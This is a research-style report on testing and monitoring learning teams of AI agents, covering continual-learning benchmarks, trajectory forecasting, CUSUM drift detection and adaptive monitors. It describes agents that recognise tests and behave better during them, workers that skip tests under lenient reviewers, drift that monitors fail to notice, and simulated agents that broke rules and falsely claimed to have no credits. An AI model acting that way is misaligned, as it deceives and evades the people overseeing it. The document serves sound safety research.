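### Retention in teams

Tomilin and colleagues built MEAL to test how well teams remember over sequences of up to 100 tasks. Its main game is based on Overcooked, in which agents put onions in pots, wait for the soup to cook and deliver it. Each new task is a different kitchen. A score of 1 equals the best that one agent could do alone. The forgetting score is the average share of a kitchen's score that the team later loses, with extra weight on early losses, so 0 means that nothing is lost. The June 2026 version gives these results for teams of two:

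| Method | Protection for earlier tasks | Score, easy kitchens | Forgetting, easy | Score, hard kitchens | Forgetting, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.59 |
| EWC | Penalties from all earlier tasks | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| Online EWC | Penalties that fade with age | 1.61 | 0.00 | 1.13 | 0.02 |
| AGEM | Saved experience that limits each update | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.41 |
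| PackNet | A separate, frozen part of the network for each task | 1.75 | 0.00 | 1.29 | 0.00 |

Short tests can give the wrong ranking. Over ten easy kitchens, EWC scored 1.60 and Online EWC 1.55. Over 100 kitchens, EWC fell to 0.23 while Online EWC still scored 1.45. EWC adds a penalty for every task until the weights can hardly move. Online EWC keeps a running total instead:

*new importance = γ × old importance + importance for the latest task*

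Here *γ* is between 0 and 1. If *γ* were 0.9, the first task's importance would shrink to about 12% of its original value after 20 more tasks and to 0.5% after 50. This fading lets the team keep learning, but it would also weaken the protection of any safety training done at the start. The developer would have to repeat that training or exempt it from the fading.

PackNet comes closest to preserving a constraint exactly, because later training can't alter a frozen part of the network. But the system can use the right part only if it knows which task it is doing. MEAL supplies this information and gives the network a separate output layer for each task. Removing those layers cut the scores of the three methods tested to about a third. After deployment, an agent might not be told that its task or partner has changed.

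Larger teams generally forgot more. In medium kitchens with Online EWC, forgetting was 0.06 with two agents, 0.10 with three and 0.82 with four. In a game where agents spread out to cover landmarks, forgetting stayed at about 0.05 as teams grew from three to eight, but the score fell from 0.52 to 0.18, so the larger teams had less to forget.

Another test kept the kitchen the same and changed the partner. One agent learned to work with eight partners in turn, each with a frozen policy. With ordinary training, the agent's score with each partner collapsed soon after it started training with the next, while Online EWC preserved much more of that score. However, the agent practised with each partner for 100 million steps, which is more than any replacement reviewer could offer.

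MEAL also tests changing roles. In each task, one randomly chosen agent was the chef and could not pick up plates, while the other was the waiter and could not pick up onions. These teams scored 0.68, compared with 0.90 for teams without roles. The restrictions explain part of the gap, but the agents also failed to carry skills over from one role to the other.

The most important result for oversight is that teamwork can change even when the score stays almost the same. Tomilin and colleagues measured how much the agents' mixes of actions differed, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). They then calculated how much of this difference the team later lost, using the same method as for forgetting. In easy kitchens, EWC teams lost 1% of their score but 58% of the difference between agents. Online EWC teams lost 6% of their score and 28% of the difference.

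In a coding team, a similar change could mean that the worker and the reviewer have begun to do the same things. A company that counted only finished repairs would not notice. Measuring how much the two agents differ could reveal the change, but it would miss a complete swap of jobs because the difference between them would stay the same.

Newer methods also focus on skills. Tomilin and colleagues describe MACPro (2024), which adds output layers as tasks arrive, and COMAD (2026), which builds a growing library of coordination skills from recorded data. MEAL measures soup deliveries and coordination, and its results show that a team can retain skills. They don't show whether a team would retain a prohibition, because MEAL gives the agents no safety rule to keep.

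### What has been tried with language models

The results so far in this section come from small networks in games. The nearest equivalent of Melting Pot for language models is the 2024 Concordia contest, which Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. Twenty-five teams wrote scaffolds for the same model, the nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. In text, the agents bargained over fruit, agreed on a pub or decided whether to strike. The organisers then tested the agents with unfamiliar partners in 14 new scenarios.

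The average score was 0.426 on a scale from the worst possible result to the best. Only five agents did significantly better than the rational agent baseline. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required abilities such as persuasion, negotiation or following conventions. Several participants reported that their agents had done much better in the practice scenarios, which suggests overfitting. The model is far weaker than the leading models of 2026, so the average is poor evidence about current agents. The gap between practice and test may persist in newer agents, because Melting Pot found the same gap with very different agents.

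*The Collaboration Gap* (2025) presents a benchmark that tests whether language models can adapt to one another in ordinary language, without shared training or an agreed protocol. This is closer to how a company would combine agents from several suppliers. Like the Concordia contest, the benchmark measures how well agents work together, not whether they follow a safety rule while doing so.

Type inference would be fairly easy to add to a language-model team. The scaffold could count a reviewer's decisions, calculate the odds that the reviewer is lenient, and put them in the worker's prompt, where an overseer could read them too. But the worker would still have an incentive to skip the tests when its prompt indicates a lenient reviewer.

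EWC and PackNet cannot protect agents that learn only by writing notes, because there are no weight updates to restrict. An operator could get something like PackNet's protection by putting safety rules in a file that the agent can read but not edit. However, Shao and colleagues found that other notes can weaken an agent's refusals, so a rule may lose its effect even if its text stays the same. For a rule such as the ban on approving one's own code, a reference monitor with a record of contributors is more dependable, because it works whatever the agent has learned.

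## Testing a system that will keep changing

A reference monitor cannot check for an agent's tendencies, such as a willingness to write malicious code when the request sounds reasonable. Testers have to measure how the agents behave, and those measurements go out of date if the agents learn.

### How test results expire

Fazl Barez, writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in January 2026, argued that a learning system's test results become less accurate over time. He imagines a coding assistant that refuses to write malware during testing and then learns from its users for six months. Security researchers ask it legitimate questions about vulnerabilities, and it becomes better at exploiting them. Other users object when it refuses a request, and most of them have a good reason, so it learns to refuse less often, while the evaluators' report still describes how it behaved on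 the first day.

Barez thought that frontier models were still some way from updating their weights during use, but agents that learn through notes already raise the same problem.

Retesting does not fully solve the problem, because a learning system also learns from the tests. Suppose testers send the reviewer 50 changes with planted faults and tell it which faults it missed. The reviewer saves notes on them and does better in the next test, even if it is no better at finding faults in real work. It might also learn to recognise tests and take more care during them.

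Testers can avoid teaching the agent by testing a copy. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this with long coding sessions donated by programmers. They copied a session's text at several points, asked the copy an unrelated question, such as its favourite programming language, and then discarded the copy. A model tends to reply that it has no preferences when asked in a fresh chat, but may name a language after hours of coding.

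The researchers scored how closely each reply kept to an assistant's usual manner, on a scale from 0 to 3. Of 23 models, 17 scored at least 0.3 lower after one representative session than after meaningless text of the same length. The shift was often present at the earliest point measured. Text from an unrelated session had a similar effect, so the cause seems to be real work in general rather than the events of one session. Tests from a blank start can therefore miss how a model behaves in the middle of a job, although a change of manner is not a safety failure.

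Copying a whole team is harder because testers would have to copy all four coding agents, their notes, the task board and the code at the same moment. Otherwise, the copied reviewer might respond to tasks that no longer exist. Copying also doesn't help if an agent has already learned to recognise tests.

Barez wants evaluators to report how long their results will stay valid. To do that, they need to know how many situations the test left out and how fast behaviour is changing.

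### Counting assignments and failures

If eight distinct agents can each hold any one of five roles, there are 5⁸ = 390,625 possible assignments, including those that leave some roles unfilled. Testing each one for a minute would take about nine months. If every role needs at least one agent, 126,000 assignments remain. If the agents are identical copies and roles can go unfilled, only the number of agents in each role matters, which leaves 495 assignments.

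Once the copies learn and each agent has its own notes, they are no longer identical, and the number of distinct role assignments goes back up to 390,625. The roles each agent held before also begin to matter, and there are about 153 billion possible sequences of two assignments.

Testers can cover much of this with far fewer runs if failures depend on the roles of only two agents at a time. Eight agents form 28 pairs, and each pair can have 25 combinations of roles, which makes 700 cases. Each assignment of roles to all eight agents covers 28 of them, so testers need at least 25 assignments and in practice a few dozen. They could still miss a failure that needs three particular agents in three particular roles.

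Failure rates are also difficult to estimate. Suppose the team completes 3,000 test runs without a serious failure. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no serious failures would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%, but only if the runs are independent and resemble real use, someone would have noticed any failure, and the system will stay the same.

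If learning makes the failure rate grow by 5% a week, the rate doubles in about 14 weeks and is 12.6 times as high after a year. A company that runs 10,000 tasks a day might go from ten failures a day to 126 over that year. To be confident that the rate will still be below 0.1% after a year, the company would need about 38,000 test runs without a failure at the start, instead of 3,000.

The 5% is only an illustration. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) measured an agent that learned from harmless web tasks for more than 800 steps. The success rate of attacks on it rose slowly, from an already very high 52% or so to just over 55%. The increase may also be uneven, as with the simulated customer-service agent whose safety held steady for 60 rounds and then dropped suddenly.

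The assumption that trials are independent is also easy to break, and many trials of a few situations provide much less evidence than their number suggests. In *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) disturbed a language model's internal calculations at points where it strongly preferred one next token. The following ten tokens never changed in 2,560 trials, which seems to put the rate of change at no more than about 0.1%. But all the trials came from five of the model's turns in one discussion, and an eighth of them applied a disturbance of zero as a check. In other scenarios, the output changed in 3 of 1,820 trials, all in the same turn.

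One answer is to test after every change. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (2022) recommends testing throughout learning where possible, especially for safety-critical uses. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) calls for a safety check when an agent updates itself and another when it uses what it has stored. Testing after every change is realistic for a product with a few updates a day. But if each of the four coding agents saves ten notes a day, repeating the 3,000-run test after every note would take 120,000 runs a day.

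### Running the system forward

Pacchiardi and colleagues agree that testing after every update would be ideal, but consider it infeasible for systems that learn often and separately for each user. They propose studying trajectories instead. Evaluators would map the behavioural profiles that a system can reach and how likely it is to reach them, and then forecast where a particular copy is heading. The method has five steps:

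1. **Simulate long use.** Evaluators run many copies of the system through long series of sessions in a sandbox, a closed test environment. They can write the inputs themselves, simulate users who react to the system, or let the system choose what to do next.
2. **Let it learn.** The system receives feedback from fixed rules, simulated people or its own reflections. It learns through every mechanism that it will have in use.
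3. **Pause and measure.** At regular intervals, evaluators switch learning off and test the system's abilities and tendencies. Each pause adds one point to the trajectory.
4. **Train a monitor.** The runs supply examples of a state, the interactions that followed and the profile that resulted. A forecasting model learns to predict the profile from the state and the coming interactions.
5. **Forecast during use.** The monitor estimates where each deployed copy is heading, how certain the forecast is, and whether the inputs look like an attempt at manipulation.

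For the coding team, evaluators might simulate three months of fault reports and pause every week to give the reviewer 100 untested changes. If copies of the reviewer that save notes about urgent deadlines usually become lenient a month later, the monitor can learn the connection. The company could then act when a deployed reviewer saves such a note, without waiting for it to approve bad code. The monitor's probabilities also need to be calibrated, so events it gives a 20% chance should happen about 20% of the time.

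The weekly measurements contain noise. A reviewer that rejects 90% of untested changes on average can easily reject 86 out of 100 in one test and 93 in the next. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) therefore recommends repeating a task with the model, tools and starting memory held fixed. Evaluators can then see how much results vary by chance before they attribute a difference to drift.

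Several benchmarks cover parts of this design. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures how much systems improve with experience, separately from what their models could already do. In its tests, keeping earlier work in the context window helped more than dedicated memory systems did. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) separates learning episodes from evaluation episodes and examines whether the order of tasks matters. But *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) warns that many tests give the agent a ready-made history. Such tests show whether the agent can use a record, but not whether it learned anything during the test. These benchmarks mostly measure ability. For safety, SEABENCH compared agents before and after learning, and the customer-service simulation tested its agent every ten rounds, a small-scale version of the pause-and-measure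 step.

Forecasting has had less testing. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) trains a model to predict how a reasoning model will behave on related runs after seeing one example of its reasoning. This supports the idea that a forecaster can learn from examples, but the reasoning model in this test doesn't change with experience.

*Predict Before You Modify* (Xie, Xu and Jiang, 2026) comes closer to the proposal. In it, an agent rewrites its own program over 40 rounds. Before each new version runs, a forecaster predicts how it will do on each task, and if the prediction is worse than the current version's score, the agent revises its draft once. The agent also uses the forecaster's past errors to update it. In tests on later changes, the updated forecaster beat the old one in 19 of 28 comparisons. If each comparison were a coin toss, it would win at least 19 about 4% of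 the time. Agents with a forecaster also found good versions sooner than agents without one.

Xie and colleagues' forecaster predicts task scores one step ahead. A safety monitor would have to predict rarer events much further ahead. It would also have to deal with changes that accumulate from thousands of small experiences, whereas the forecaster could read each change as a piece of code.

### What a group would require

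Pacchiardi and colleagues treat other AI systems as part of the environment and do not discuss changing roles. They do not propose extending their method to a team; that extension is an inference from this report's earlier sections.

The simulated partners would have to learn too. If the workers in the sandbox are frozen, the reviewer will never face workers that have discovered what it overlooks. Evaluators can copy a company's own agents, but they would have to use stand-ins for a supplier's or a rival's agents, and the stand-ins may learn differently.

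The simulation also needs role changes at realistic times. Evaluators could schedule some themselves, for example by replacing the reviewer in week two of one run and week ten of another. They should leave others to the planner, because a planner that rewards agents with good records creates a feedback loop that evaluators would miss if they used a fixed schedule.

At each pause, evaluators would have to stop the whole group, because if only the reviewer stops learning, the workers will keep adapting to a temporarily fixed reviewer. The evaluators should then test each agent in its present role and in the roles it might hold next. With four agents and three roles, that makes 12 tests per pause, plus a test of the whole team. The team test is needed because, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a group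 of safe agents is not necessarily safe.

The monitor would need the state of every agent, any shared memory and the record of assignments. Its forecasts would depend on decisions that the planner has not made yet. For example, it would be useful to forecast that the second worker will probably become lenient if it reviews code for the next month, but an operator who hears only that the worker is safe may draw the wrong conclusion. Training data would also be scarce. Agents in one run influence one another, so 100 runs of eight agents provide closer to 100 independent examples than 800.

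### Fifteen days in a simulated town

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the longest tests of agent groups so far. Their company, Emergence AI, built a simulated town with more than 40 locations, over 120 tools and three kinds of lasting memory. Ten agents lived in each of five copies of the town for 15 days. They could trade, write, vote on new rules and attack one another, and they died if they ran out of energy. The rules banned violence, theft and arson.

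Four of the towns each used a single model, and the fifth mixed all four models. The table gives the share of agents' actions that broke those bans.

| Model | Agents alive after 15 days, town with one model | Banned actions, town with one model | Banned actions, mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0% | 0.04% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 4.6% | 0.4% |
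| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

Three agents survived in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's good behaviour depends partly on the agents around it. The figures for Grok are the best evidence for this, but its own town died out within four days, so the two rates cover different lengths of time. The rise for Claude comes from three banned actions in more than 8,000, too few to establish a trend.

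The model alone did not determine how agents behaved either. Of the three agents in the mixed town that ran on Gemini, two committed 216 of the town's 237 banned actions, while the third committed three. The agents had different roles and different experiences, and the study cannot separate the effects of the two. A tester who sampled only the third agent would have formed a very different view of the model than one who sampled the other two.

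Measuring behaviour was hard even with complete logs. A language model flagged 44 possible deceptions in the mixed and Gemini towns, and a check against the towns' records confirmed only 17. The Claude town, which had no banned actions, had the most confirmed deceptions. In 18 cases, an agent there asked others for credits and falsely claimed to have none left.

The towns diverged within the first week, and Akkil and colleagues suggest that early behaviour could predict how a group will end up, though they did not train a forecaster to test this. The towns also ran different models, so the early differences may only have reflected which model each town was running. A harder test would start many groups with the same mix of models and predict which ones go wrong. The researchers ran each set-up several times and found the same overall pattern, but they report figures from only one run of each.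 Roles stayed fixed, and the four models were cheap ones, not their makers' strongest.

*Agent Drift* (2026) puts the median onset of drift at 73 interactions. That figure comes from a simulation of agent teams, so it depends on the simulation's assumptions and is not a measurement of real agents.

### Small differences that grow

Forecasts work best if similar starting points lead to similar results. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that learning systems may be chaotic, as the rock-paper-scissors players described earlier were. Small errors then grow exponentially:

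*error after time t = starting error × 2^(t ÷ doubling time)*

Suppose a monitor's estimate of the reviewer's rejection rate is off by 1 percentage point, and the error doubles every week. It will reach 10 points after 3.3 weeks. If the initial estimate were ten times more precise, the error would take only another 3.3 weeks to reach 10 points. Random systems can also amplify small differences, so randomness in the agents' outputs does not remove the problem.

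In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) tested whether small changes to a question affect the decisions of committees of five language-model agents. The agents discussed a policy question for 20 rounds and then chose among three options. The researchers removed all randomness, so repeating a discussion produced the same text. They then wrote 20 versions of each question that differed only in wording or layout. The discussions diverged, and in many of the 12 scenarios some versions led to a different decision. When the agents judged independently instead of discussing the question, their decisions were often less sensitive to wording.

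The researchers also ran committees on commercial services, where some randomness remains even at the most predictable setting. From the growth rates they report for one scenario, it is possible to calculate how much the average gap between repeated runs grew from round 3 to round 20:

| Committee | Without assigned roles | With assigned roles |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | 1.5 times | 2.5 times |
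| Several models | 5.0 times | 2.4 times |

Assigning roles made a committee of copies less predictable and a mixed committee more predictable. Reassigning roles in a team might therefore change how far ahead a monitor can predict what the agents do, as well as what they do. Shortening the agents' memory from the last 15 arguments to the last 3 helped by slowing the growth of the gap in all four scenarios tested.

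Shimao and colleagues do not claim to have proved chaos, and 20 rounds are too few to show that exponential growth would continue. Many small differences also fade. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai later followed 15 discussions in which a disturbance had changed the text at a point where the model's options were almost equally likely. The wording stayed different in all 15, but the final decision changed in only three. Because the researchers had selected these cases, the results show that a small change can alter the decision but don't show how often this happens.

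### Groups that can settle in more than one state

A map of possible behaviour can also be incomplete because a system has several attractors, states that it moves towards and tends to stay in. Every simulated run may end in a harmless state even though a different history would lead to a harmful one. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that stored notes could have this effect, because what an agent has saved influences what it retrieves and saves next.

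Groups of language models can behave this way. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), researchers temporarily added agents that never changed their opinion. On one topic, the rest of the group adopted that opinion and kept it after the added agents had left. Two groups with the same members could therefore hold opposite opinions because of their different pasts. A theoretical analysis in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) similarly finds that when large groups choose between two words, agreement on either word is stable for some models and word pairs.

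A few test runs can easily miss a rare end state. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports 72 runs with groups of 20 agents, eight runs for each of nine combinations of incentives. Every run ended the same way when one incentive clearly dominated, but one or two of the eight ended differently when two incentives were nearly balanced. If one run in eight goes wrong, an evaluator who tries only three has about a 67% chance of missing the problem.

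A group may show signs that it is about to tip into another state. *Human Values Matter* (2026) uses the idea that a system near a tipping point recovers more slowly from disturbances. In its simulated communities, 98.5% of a deviation remained after one round under one condition and 95.8% under another. At those rates, half the deviation would be gone after about 46 rounds under the first condition and 16 under the second. A monitor could watch for such slowing, but this would be less useful if a single event pushed the group into another state, as an attacker might try to do.

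### Why one example is easier than a proof

Evaluators can show that small differences grow by finding one pair of nearly identical starts that diverge, and that a harmful end state exists by finding one run that settles there. If the agents act at random, evaluators would need to repeat the runs to be sure that the difference was not just luck, but the task is still manageable. Even a thousand good runs cannot rule out either problem, because that requires an argument covering every state the system could reach, including states that no simulation has visited.

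Such an argument is possible for some simple learning rules. Suppose a planner estimates each worker's reliability as follows, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0:

*new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × latest result*

Two planners start with estimates of 0.2 and 0.8 for the same worker. If they see the same results, the gap between their estimates shrinks by 10% after each task, from 0.6 to 0.07 after 20 tasks and 0.003 after 50. This holds for any sequence of results, so the estimates can't move further apart or settle at different values. Pacchiardi and colleagues call update rules like this contractive and recommend that developers look for them.

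But the proof assumes that both planners see the same results. If each planner gives work only to workers it rates above 0.5, the planner that starts at 0.2 never gives this worker a task, so its estimate never changes. The other planner may go on trusting the worker for months. The learning rule is still contractive, but the planner and the worker together have two end states. For a group, developers would need a proof that covers how work is assigned, and no one has such a proof for agents that learn by writing notes in ordinary language.

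Pacchiardi and colleagues also note a trade-off in what drives an agent to explore. A curious agent reaches states that evaluators would otherwise miss, but its path is harder to predict. An agent that avoids surprises is steadier, but may settle in a state it cannot easily leave.

### Objections to the proposal

Perhaps no general-purpose learning system can avoid these obstacles. Pacchiardi and colleagues reply that this is an empirical question and that trajectory tests are the way to answer it. Their reply is a good reason to run the tests, but it doesn't yet justify relying on the forecasts. If the objection is right, companies may benefit most from finding out where forecasts stop working, and could limit their systems' learning accordingly.

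A more practical objection is that companies already have filters that block harmful outputs, whatever caused them. Pacchiardi and colleagues would keep these filters, but they reply that a filter may miss a new kind of harmful behaviour or catch it too late. This reply is convincing for teams of agents, because a lenient reviewer's approvals look just like proper ones.

Others argue that evaluators already do something similar when they retrain a model or try to provoke bad behaviour before release, or that full testing is impossible anyway because users can build so many different agents. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept most of this, and see their method as extending present practice by adding information about how each copy is used. Another suggestion is to borrow the methods of traditional online learning, where researchers test a system after every step. Pacchiardi and colleagues reply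 that those systems learn a few well-defined tasks, whereas a general-purpose agent has too many tasks, and too many separately learning copies, to test this way.

### What remains untested

Separate studies have tried long simulations, pauses for measurement and forecasts of an agent's next version. None of the studies above combines these methods to forecast a safety failure over many sessions, and none forecasts the behaviour of a group whose agents learn and change roles. It is also unknown whether a monitor that works in a sandbox would work with real users, who may behave in ways that no one simulated.

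Testing the forecasts for a group would take a long time. Suppose one group in 100 fails within 15 days. Evaluators would need about 300 runs to see three failures, which is hardly enough to check a forecast. If they can run 20 groups at once, the runs would take 225 days, and the company may have replaced its models by then. Evaluators could speed up the simulated clock or start groups close to failure, but they would then have to show that the results carry over to ordinary use.

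Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages, from simulation to real work, with exposure to possible harm rising gradually. A company could give a new team low-risk tasks, compare its behaviour with the forecasts, and expand its work only if the two match. This would produce evidence from real use early, when mistakes are less serious. It would not show how the team behaves with dangerous tasks or after a longer history.

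## Detecting change and approving updates during use

Forecasting monitors are still unproven for groups of agents, so a company also needs to notice changes soon after they happen and control which ones take effect.

### The CUSUM rule

Statisticians call the first task sequential change detection. A monitor receives results one at a time, such as whether a checked action failed, and decides after each one whether to raise an alarm. Making the monitor more sensitive lets it detect real changes sooner but causes more false alarms.

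CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", is a standard method that E. S. Page published in 1954. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, describe it as a running score that starts at zero:

*new score = old score + log(probability of the result after the change ÷ its probability before the change)*

After each result, the monitor adds a log-likelihood ratio to a running score. The ratio is positive for results that are more likely if the change it is meant to detect has occurred. If the new score would be negative, the monitor resets it to zero so that a long period of good behaviour doesn't hide a later run of failures. If the score reaches a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm.

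Suppose the coding team normally fails in 1% of its actions, and the company wants to know if the rate rises to 3%. With natural logarithms, each failure adds log(0.03 ÷ 0.01), or 1.10, to the score, and each success subtracts 0.0204, so about 54 successes cancel one failure. While the failure rate is 1%, the score tends to fall and keeps returning to zero. At 3%, it rises by 0.0132 per check on average.

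According to *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025), Gary Lorden showed in 1971 that a threshold of log *γ* keeps false alarms at least *γ* checks apart on average. To keep them at least 10,000 checks apart on average, the threshold is 9.2. After the change, the monitor needs about 9.2 ÷ 0.0132, or 700, checks to reach it. This takes less time if someone checks more of the team's actions.

| Share of actions checked | Actions before the alarm | Time at 10,000 actions a day | Extra failures in that time |
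|---|---|---|---|
| All | 700 | Under 2 hours | 14 |
| 10% | 7,000 | 17 hours | 140 |
| 1% | 70,000 | 7 days | 1,400 |

Lorden's result gives only a minimum gap between false alarms, and for these rates it is very cautious. If the old rate is exactly 1%, false alarms will be more than a million checks apart. A threshold of about 4.2 would keep them about 10,000 checks apart and cut the detection delay to roughly 300 checks. But if the old rate is actually 1.5%, the lower threshold will produce a false alarm roughly every 2,000 checks. Ten failures in a test of 1,000 actions are consistent with both rates.

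The monitor is also designed to detect a rise of a particular size. With the scores above, the failure rate has to exceed about 1.8% before the score rises on average, so a lasting increase from 1% to 1.5% could go unnoticed for a long time. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* describes versions that test for many possible new rates at once, but these usually need more computation.

These calculations assume that checks are independent, but in a team, one bad note in a shared file can cause a series of failures. Lai extended the theory to dependent results in 1998 by using the probability of each result given all earlier results, but nobody knows those probabilities for language-model agents. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) makes a similar objection to classic CUSUM methods, which often need a known or simple description of normal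 behaviour. The paper instead uses a family of tests that work like bets against the claim that nothing has changed, with winnings that tend to grow only if the claim is false.

A company can also supplement a small number of human labels with labels predicted by a language model. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), this significantly shortened the time to an alarm on question-answering tasks, and more accurate labelling models shortened it more. For the coding team, a model could label every action while people check 1%.

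### How role changes mislead a monitor

A monitor needs a baseline failure rate to treat as normal, and that rate may depend on an agent's role. Suppose one agent fails in 0.5% of its actions as a worker and 3% as a reviewer. When 20% of its actions are reviews, its overall failure rate is 1%. If the planner then makes it a full-time reviewer, the rate rises to 3%. A monitor that tracks only the overall rate will raise an alarm after about 700 checks, although the agent has not changed.

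Public-health agencies face the same difficulty. *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus* notes that new surveillance methods can make disease rates appear to change when they haven't.

A role change can also hide real drift. Suppose the agent stops reviewing just as its failure rate as a worker doubles from 0.5% to 1%. Its overall rate stays at 1%, so the monitor doesn't detect the drift.

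One baseline per role isn't enough either. Suppose one reviewer fails in 1% of reviews and another in 3%, and they share the work equally, so the role has a failure rate of 2%. Both reviewers' failure rates then rise by half, to 1.5% and 4.5%, and the planner sends all reviews to the better one. The role's failure rate falls to 1.5% even though both reviewers have gotten worse.

The company therefore needs a baseline for each agent in each role, or 12 baselines for four agents and three roles. If the checks are spread evenly, noticing a rise from 1% to 3% for one agent in one role takes about 8,400 checks across the team. If the company checks 1% of actions, the team takes about 840,000 actions before the rise is noticed. The company can reduce this delay by checking every action for a while after each role change.

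Pooling the results of similar agents also reduces the delay. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, calculated the effect for a monitor that averages a model's last 20 answers. If the model normally gets 80% right, a monitor using one conversation can detect only drops of about 24 percentage points or more, given a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection. Pooling six conversations lowers this threshold to 10 points, and pooling 18 lowers it to 5. In Şenol's simulations, actual detectors needed drops about twice as large. Pooling helps only if the conversations are alike, so a company that pools agents with different roles or experiences may recreate the errors that separate baselines prevent.

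One compromise is to keep separate monitors and compare their results. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) proposes this for a medical model used at several clinical centres, with one monitoring process for each centre. In the coding team, alarms for every reviewer at once would suggest that the code changes they receive have become harder, while alarms for one agent in all its roles would suggest that the agent has changed.

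### Monitors calibrated on an older system

Even separate baselines go out of date. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that a monitor calibrated on the version of a system that was released may raise alarms about inputs the system has since learned to handle, or miss new kinds of failure. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists other sources of drift, including users' prompts, tools, and the policy that governs refusals. Overseers can't tell from an alarm about the coding team which of these has changed.

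Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, showed that a monitor calibrated on one model can fail badly on another. The monitor applied CUSUM to records of each step, such as the agent's text and tool calls, and learned only from healthy runs. Dubey calibrated it on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, then used it on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model performing the same tasks. Its score for ranking failing runs above healthy ones was 0.527, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it flagged 75% of the healthy runs. Recalibrating it on the Llama model's own runs raised the ranking score to 0.885.

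Replacing the model behind an agent changes it more than most learning during use does, so this is an extreme case. A similar change happens when a planner gives the reviewer's role to an agent built on another model. The company would need to collect healthy runs from the new reviewer before it could trust the alarms, and the new reviewer would already be at work during that time.

Dubey also tested a check that needs no calibration. It recalculates an agent's stated total from the tools' results. On the same runs, it caught 60% of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, whereas the monitor caught 54% and flagged 17% of the healthy runs. The check also worked unchanged on the Llama model. It can replace statistical monitoring only where software can calculate the right answer, which rules out most judgements about whether code is safe.

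A second problem is that the baseline may already contain the drift. Şenol gave three language models conversations of 100 turns in which they had to keep track of budgets, stock or other quantities. When the models could see the full conversation, their accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. This happened even in the conversations meant to show normal behaviour, where the questions did not get harder.

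Signals that can be measured without knowing the correct answers gave no reliable warning of falling accuracy. When GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% to 8%, its repeated answers to the same question became slightly more alike. A model can reason consistently from its own earlier wrong figure. A coding agent could likewise keep building coherently on an incorrect note, although the tasks tested were narrow and none of the three models was among the strongest available.

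To address this, Şenol gave the model a verified summary of the current figures instead of the conversation, which raised accuracy by 52 to 59 percentage points. A company could do the same for a team's record of assignments, which software can keep accurately, but not for a reviewer's judgement.

### Monitors that learn what is normal

A monitor can avoid going out of date by updating its baseline during use. But if it updates too readily, it may come to treat drift as normal.

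Two rules from disease surveillance show how this happens. *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* describes rules that raise an alarm when the latest count is more than three standard deviations above the average of seven earlier counts. The first rule uses the seven counts just before the latest. The second skips the two counts just before the latest and uses the seven before those, which helps keep the start of an outbreak out of the baseline.

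Suppose the count rises by the same amount, one step, each time. The latest count is then four steps above the first rule's average and six above the second's. But the rise also spreads out the seven earlier counts, giving them a standard deviation of about 2.2 steps, so the latest count is 1.9 standard deviations above the average under the first rule and 2.8 under the second. A perfectly steady rise never triggers either rule, however long it lasts.

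*OpenEvoShield* (2026) applies adaptive monitoring to groups of language-model agents. It updates its model of attacks about ten times as fast as its model of normal behaviour. The two speeds are meant to let it keep up with attackers, who change their methods quickly, without raising an alarm whenever ordinary agents get new tools or tasks.

The system turns each round of messages between agents into a list of numbers, which it treats as a point in space. Normal behaviour is a region around a centre that moves after every round:

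*new centre = (1 − α) × old centre + α × latest point*

Here *α* is the slow learning rate, normally 0.0001. A separate group of classifiers learns to recognise attacks at the faster rate, using EWC to limit forgetting. The system labels messages "unknown" if they fit none of the attacks it has learned.

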